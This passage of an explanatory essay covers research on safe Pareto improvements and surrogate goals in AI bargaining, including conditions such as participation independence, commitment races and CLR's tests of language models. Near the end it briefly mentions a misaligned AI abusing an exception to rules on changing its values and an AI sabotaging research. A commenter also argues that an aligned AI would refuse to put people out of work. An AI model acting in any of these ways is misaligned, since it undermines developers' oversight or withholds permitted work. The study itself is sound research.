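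Now suppose they agree beforehand that a clash will lead to a milder contest, which pays each 30. Demanding 60 now gives A 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5, so A demands 60. B expects 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 30 = 37.5, down from 50, so B does better by rejecting the agreement. Their combined payoff also falls, from 100 to 90, because they now clash a quarter of the time instead of never.

The risk of a fight kept A's demand down, but it no longer deters A once A gets more than 20 from a clash. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is why insurers worry that insured people will take less care. The milder contest could not hurt B if A kept asking for 50, but A picks a different demand because it knows the milder contest is available.

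B could therefore insist on what DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, calls participation independence: A must make the same demands as it would have made if B had not joined the SPI. If A would have asked an outsider for 50, it must also ask B for 50, so B cannot lose by joining.

In this example B wouldn't gain either, since a demand of 50 never led to a fight. B gains only if some fights would have happened anyway. Suppose A has a one-in-five chance of being stubborn and asking for 60 whatever the payoff from a clash. B then expects 46 without the SPI, 47.5 with an SPI that meets the condition, and still only 37.5 with one that doesn't.

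But participation independence may be too weak. Suppose A expects B to join, so it fixes its demand at 60 whatever B does. B gets 30 on average if it stays out and 37.5 if it joins, so it joins. A has met the condition, because its demand doesn't depend on B's choice. But B would have got 50 if A had never expected an SPI.

| Situation | A demands | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SPI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
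| SPI, and A raises its demand because B joins | 60 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| SPI, and A keeps its original demand | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A fixes 60 in advance, B stays out | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| A fixes 60 in advance, B joins | 60 | 52.5 | 37.5 |

DiGiovanni's other candidate, foreknowledge independence, would rule this out. Here it requires A to demand 50, the amount A would have demanded if it had known from the start that B would stay out. Let pᵢ be the program, or full plan for bargaining, that agent i actually chooses, pᵢᴾ the program it would have chosen if the others had kept their original programs, and pᵢᶠ the program it would have chosen if it had believed they would do so. Participation independence requires pᵢ = pᵢᴾ, and foreknowledge independence requires pᵢ = pᵢᶠ. Both also require that the SPI itself leave demands unchanged. DiGiovanni calls these working definitions and is not confident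 he will keep them.

An experimenter could give a language model A's side of this game and see whether it asks for more when clashes become less damaging. The result would be useful, but it would not settle which condition B should insist on. According to DiGiovanni, the argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear than the one for participation independence, though some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important. One point in its favour is that if other agents refuse the SPI, A's demands are no higher than before and so cause no extra fights.

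The choice would affect how developers build their systems. An AI that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to keep its demands modest, because it cares about the threats it will face. An owner who sets the demands first has less reason to keep them modest, knowing that threats will fall on something the owner doesn't care about. If foreknowledge independence is necessary, developers may have to install surrogate goals before their systems make any other bargaining commitments.

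### What the existing proofs assume

A counterpart who joins an SPI might make higher demands, and one who stays out might bargain harder against agents that use SPIs. The parties might also disagree over which SPI to adopt.

The 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé gives conditions under which agents avoid all of these problems and each prefers the same SPI. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, explains that if all agents adopt the 2024 paper's strategies, each is guaranteed at least its least preferred trade. In the game of 40s and 60s, each would get 40 after a clash instead of 0. Roughly, neither side falls back to an outcome the other prefers to conceding completely, because that would reward the other for fighting.

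DiGiovanni would like to relax several of the paper's assumptions. One is that agents commit independently, so none can influence the others by announcing a commitment early. Another is that agents can verify how a counterpart's program would have responded to programs it never faced, which is harder than checking what it did. The proof also makes an assumption about what agents believe about those that don't use SPIs. Suppose A offers B a fallback only if B does not bargain harder against SPI users. The proof assumes A expects this condition to restrain B, but B may be following a crude rule, such as asking for more from anyone who uses SPIs at all.

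One of the paper's algorithms also needs repair because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves a counterpart little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with spotting the flaw and thinks a conditional offer would fix it, but has not yet confirmed this formally. Experiments on current models would probably not have revealed the flaw unless someone had first programmed the models to use the algorithm.

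Oesterheld has described a different problem, a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. His proofs with Conitzer compare an SPI with a default in which the delegates play the original game, not with everything else the parties could tell their delegates to do.

The game of 40s and 60s shows why this matters. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will demand 60. With a clash worth 0, A's delegate demands 40 and gets 40. Under the SPI a clash is worth 20, but the delegate bargains as though it were still worth 0, so the result is the same. If A could accept the milder contest and tell its delegate to demand 60, it would expect 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44. A would prefer that option to the SPI, even though the SPI is no worse than the default, as the theorem guarantees.

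DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap by finding changes that improve on any original strategies, so that no default has a special status. The 2024 paper aims to do this, but it relies on disputed assumptions to explain why an agent would choose such a change in advance. Until theorists resolve that dispute, an experimenter can measure how often a model accepts an SPI but may not be able to say whether accepting was wise.

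### Why capable bargainers might still clash

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting and safety, described how agents could fall into commitment races, in which each hurries to commit before the others do and may lock in a demand before thinking it through. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni finds this account useful in some contexts but tries to explain more precisely why an agent would choose not to wait.

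Suppose B can look up A's program on a trusted server before choosing its own. Looking would help B avoid a clash. But A can write its program to demand more if B has looked, because a counterpart that looks will probably adjust. If B thinks A will probably ask for 40, it does better to commit to 60 without looking, as in the original game. If A reasons in the same way, both demand 60 and get 0. Having B's program back down after a clash doesn't solve the problem, since A can exploit that too.

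Very capable agents might avoid this by reasoning alike, since each could then treat its own choice as strong evidence of the other's, and both might settle on a fair demand. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still notice different evidence or model the situation differently. He thinks it more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, with agents accurately predicting only others in their own cluster.

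Game theorists often avoid the issue by assuming an equilibrium, but B can hardly be sure of choosing the best reply to A's strategy if it has decided not to find out what that strategy is. DiGiovanni prefers to start with what A and B could reasonably believe about each other, then work out what they would do given those beliefs. This is hard because reasonable agents could believe many different things.

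Experimental records of B's past behaviour should help A predict what B will do, but A also needs a reason to extrapolate from them in one way instead of another. Some theorems give conditions under which players who learn rationally from repeated play end up in equilibrium. DiGiovanni objects that B made its earlier choices based on beliefs it has probably revised since, and perhaps in negotiations where much less was at stake. The same record is compatible with many predictions about a first negotiation over something enormous, and more data would rule out only some of them.

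DiGiovanni also criticises theorists, writing that to rely on equilibrium because it is easier to work with would be "looking under the streetlight". Theorists, like experimenters, can favour convenient questions, so a funder that simply hired more theorists might get more theorems about equilibrium and still no account of what bargainers should believe.

### What experimenters need from theorists

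Experimenters cannot score a bargaining test without deciding what counts as a mistake. CLR is testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs later. Suppose a user asks a model to draft an instruction to demand 60% whatever the other side does, and the model complies. That may be a mistake, but committing without looking can also be the best choice, as it was for B. If experimenters marked every firm commitment as a failure, developers might train models that other agents could easily exploit.

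DiGiovanni therefore concentrates on errors he considers unambiguous. A model fails if it is given the definition of an SPI and misjudges whether an arrangement is one. It also fails if it is certain about something experts still dispute, or if it makes a high-stakes commitment without considering SPIs when it had the time and a clear reason to. Someone who knows the theory has to write the answer key, and DiGiovanni offers only his "rough sense" of what belongs in it. Some participants at CLR's February workshop asked for both conceptual work and tests, which depend on each other.

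The first results are limited. The Center on Long-Term Risk's update for the first half of 2026 mentioned a brief report on models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gave no failure rates. The clearest finding so far is DiGiovanni's anecdotal report that current models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, though they help with some tasks.

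He does not expect the tests to be decisive. Unambiguous failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unclear how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. CLR plans to begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. If CLR learns less from the tests than it hopes, it will put more effort into conceptual research and into preparing AI systems to help with it.

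Theory could also change how researchers score surrogate goals. The 2026 study by Oesterheld and colleagues required a model to treat surrogate and ordinary threats alike. But a threatener may doubt that the model has the surrogate goal, and so stick to ordinary threats. DiGiovanni's agenda describes how the model could compensate the threatener for that risk. For example, it could respond to a surrogate threat costing the threatener 8 to carry out as it would to an equally credible ordinary threat costing 10. This would give the threatener a reason to switch to surrogate threats. A test that compared only threats of equal cost might fail this model, even though its owner would be safer.

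### Could the expertise be rebuilt on demand?

Ten years passed between Oesterheld's unpublished proposal of surrogate goals and the 2026 tests on language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, independently considered a similar idea, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The 2024 paper *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* identifies and addresses two important limitations of Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 paper. The parties might fail to coordinate on which safe Pareto improvement to use, and it was unclear what agents would have to believe before each would adopt one.

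A larger team might have worked faster, but some steps depended on earlier ones. Someone had to define SPIs before anyone could ask which beliefs would lead an agent to adopt one, and someone had to write the 2024 algorithm before anyone could find its flaw.

If theorists left the subject now, a good game theorist could still learn their published proofs fairly quickly, but their unpublished knowledge would be harder to recover. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the core argument of the 2024 paper does not seem to require simultaneous commitments. CLR has unpublished results in SPI theory and wants to test whether AI assistants can reproduce them. DiGiovanni's agenda also credits several objections to colleagues. Newcomers who could not consult these people would have to rediscover some of the results and the reasons for abandoning other ideas.

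A delay of a few years matters only if someone needs the answer sooner, and DiGiovanni describes a case in which a developer might. To guard against misalignment, the developer strictly forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot ask a human.

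DiGiovanni thinks this exception would add very little risk of misalignment. A developer might disagree, since a misaligned system could try to abuse any exception to a rule about its values. The case is also speculative, because the exception helps only after a catastrophe. But it illustrates the loss theorists have in mind, where advice that is easy to follow while a developer is drafting a rule may be useless once its systems have acted on that rule.

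### Would companies use the answers?

In Wei Dai's terms, the developer's rule creates an illegible problem. A company can easily see that its agent makes threats, but not that a sensible precaution has ruled out a future agreement. Dai thinks explaining such problems is almost as valuable as solving them, which supports CLR's plan to write a "pitch" for technical staff at AI companies. The pitch would include examples of models' mistakes, training practices that could rule out SPIs by accident, and historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fight so that their armies don't have to. But CLR cannot tell companies which practices to avoid until it has worked out more of the theory of when agents would accept SPIs.

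A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* doubts that explanations will achieve much. The commenter thinks the main problem is that AI developers do not want to build aligned AI and would not accept a solution to the deepest philosophical problems even if someone handed them one. As evidence, the commenter argues that a truly aligned AI would decline to put large numbers of people out of work or fill the internet with low-quality content.

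If this is right, hiring theorists to work on illegible problems would achieve little, however well they explained their results. SPIs may be a partial exception. Even a selfish company can want its own agent to avoid a ruinous fight, and the SPIs that CLR favours are designed to preserve each side's bargaining power. CLR also asks only that companies keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. A selfish company might agree to that, but its staff would first have to take the danger seriously, and they have many problems that are more immediate.

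### Is there much to lose?

DiGiovanni argues that research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is worthwhile even though capable AI systems will probably use SPIs anyway. The conflicts SPIs could prevent would be so harmful that even a small increase in the chance of their use matters. If that chance is already 90%, for example, perfect research could raise it by only ten percentage points, and real research might raise it by one.

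This reply depends on how likely such conflicts are. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophic conflict between AI systems at one in 20 should value that one-point improvement 500 times as much as someone who puts it at one in 10,000. Neither the theory nor experiments on today's models can settle which estimate is more accurate, so a funder could reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere.

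The questions might also be too hard. That explanation is least convincing for which games have SPIs, because theorists keep making progress there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), which announces Sauerberg's seminar, mentions geometric characterisations of when SPIs exist and continuing work on new abilities that would make them possible in more games. Progress on what bargainers should believe is harder to see. DiGiovanni is still deciding which definitions to use. He also wants to give developers a checklist of ways they could rule out SPIs, but accepts that it may not help if most of the risk comes from broad races to commit.

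### Could AI systems do the theory instead?

If AI systems will soon be better at this research than people, a theorist who starts now may spend years on problems that a model could later solve in a day. DiGiovanni accepts part of this argument and plans to leave some less urgent questions to AI assistants, such as how an agent's views on decision theory affect its incentive to use SPIs. He gives priority to how early AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could rule out SPIs by mistake, because an AI capable of answering that question might arrive after the mistake. He also thinks it is unclear whether general progress in AI will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

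AI systems became much better at mathematics during 2026, and can now produce some research-level proofs in a form that a computer can check. Part of SPI theory could therefore take far less work. A theorist who suspects that every game of a certain kind has an SPI could ask for a proof or a counterexample, and perhaps get one the same day. Much of the skill that takes years to learn would then matter less.

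But making proofs easier to produce would not settle whether B should insist on participation independence or foreknowledge independence. Someone has to decide which definition captures what B should care about, and whether real agents could verify that A meets it. Checking a proof by computer can show that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it gives no reason to believe them.

DiGiovanni published his low opinion of models' conceptual reasoning in April 2026, and CLR's benchmark should show whether newer models do better. Its planned tasks include repairing faulty theoretical claims, telling important objections from ones that only sound plausible, and finding places where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", which is an easy mistake to make in the example with A and B. DiGiovanni is less worried that a misaligned AI would deliberately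 sabotage this research, since SPIs are meant to benefit every party, including the AI. He is more concerned that people often can't check conceptual work quickly, which makes it hard to know which tasks to trust an assistant with. Even to write the benchmark, CLR needs people who can already recognize a good answer.
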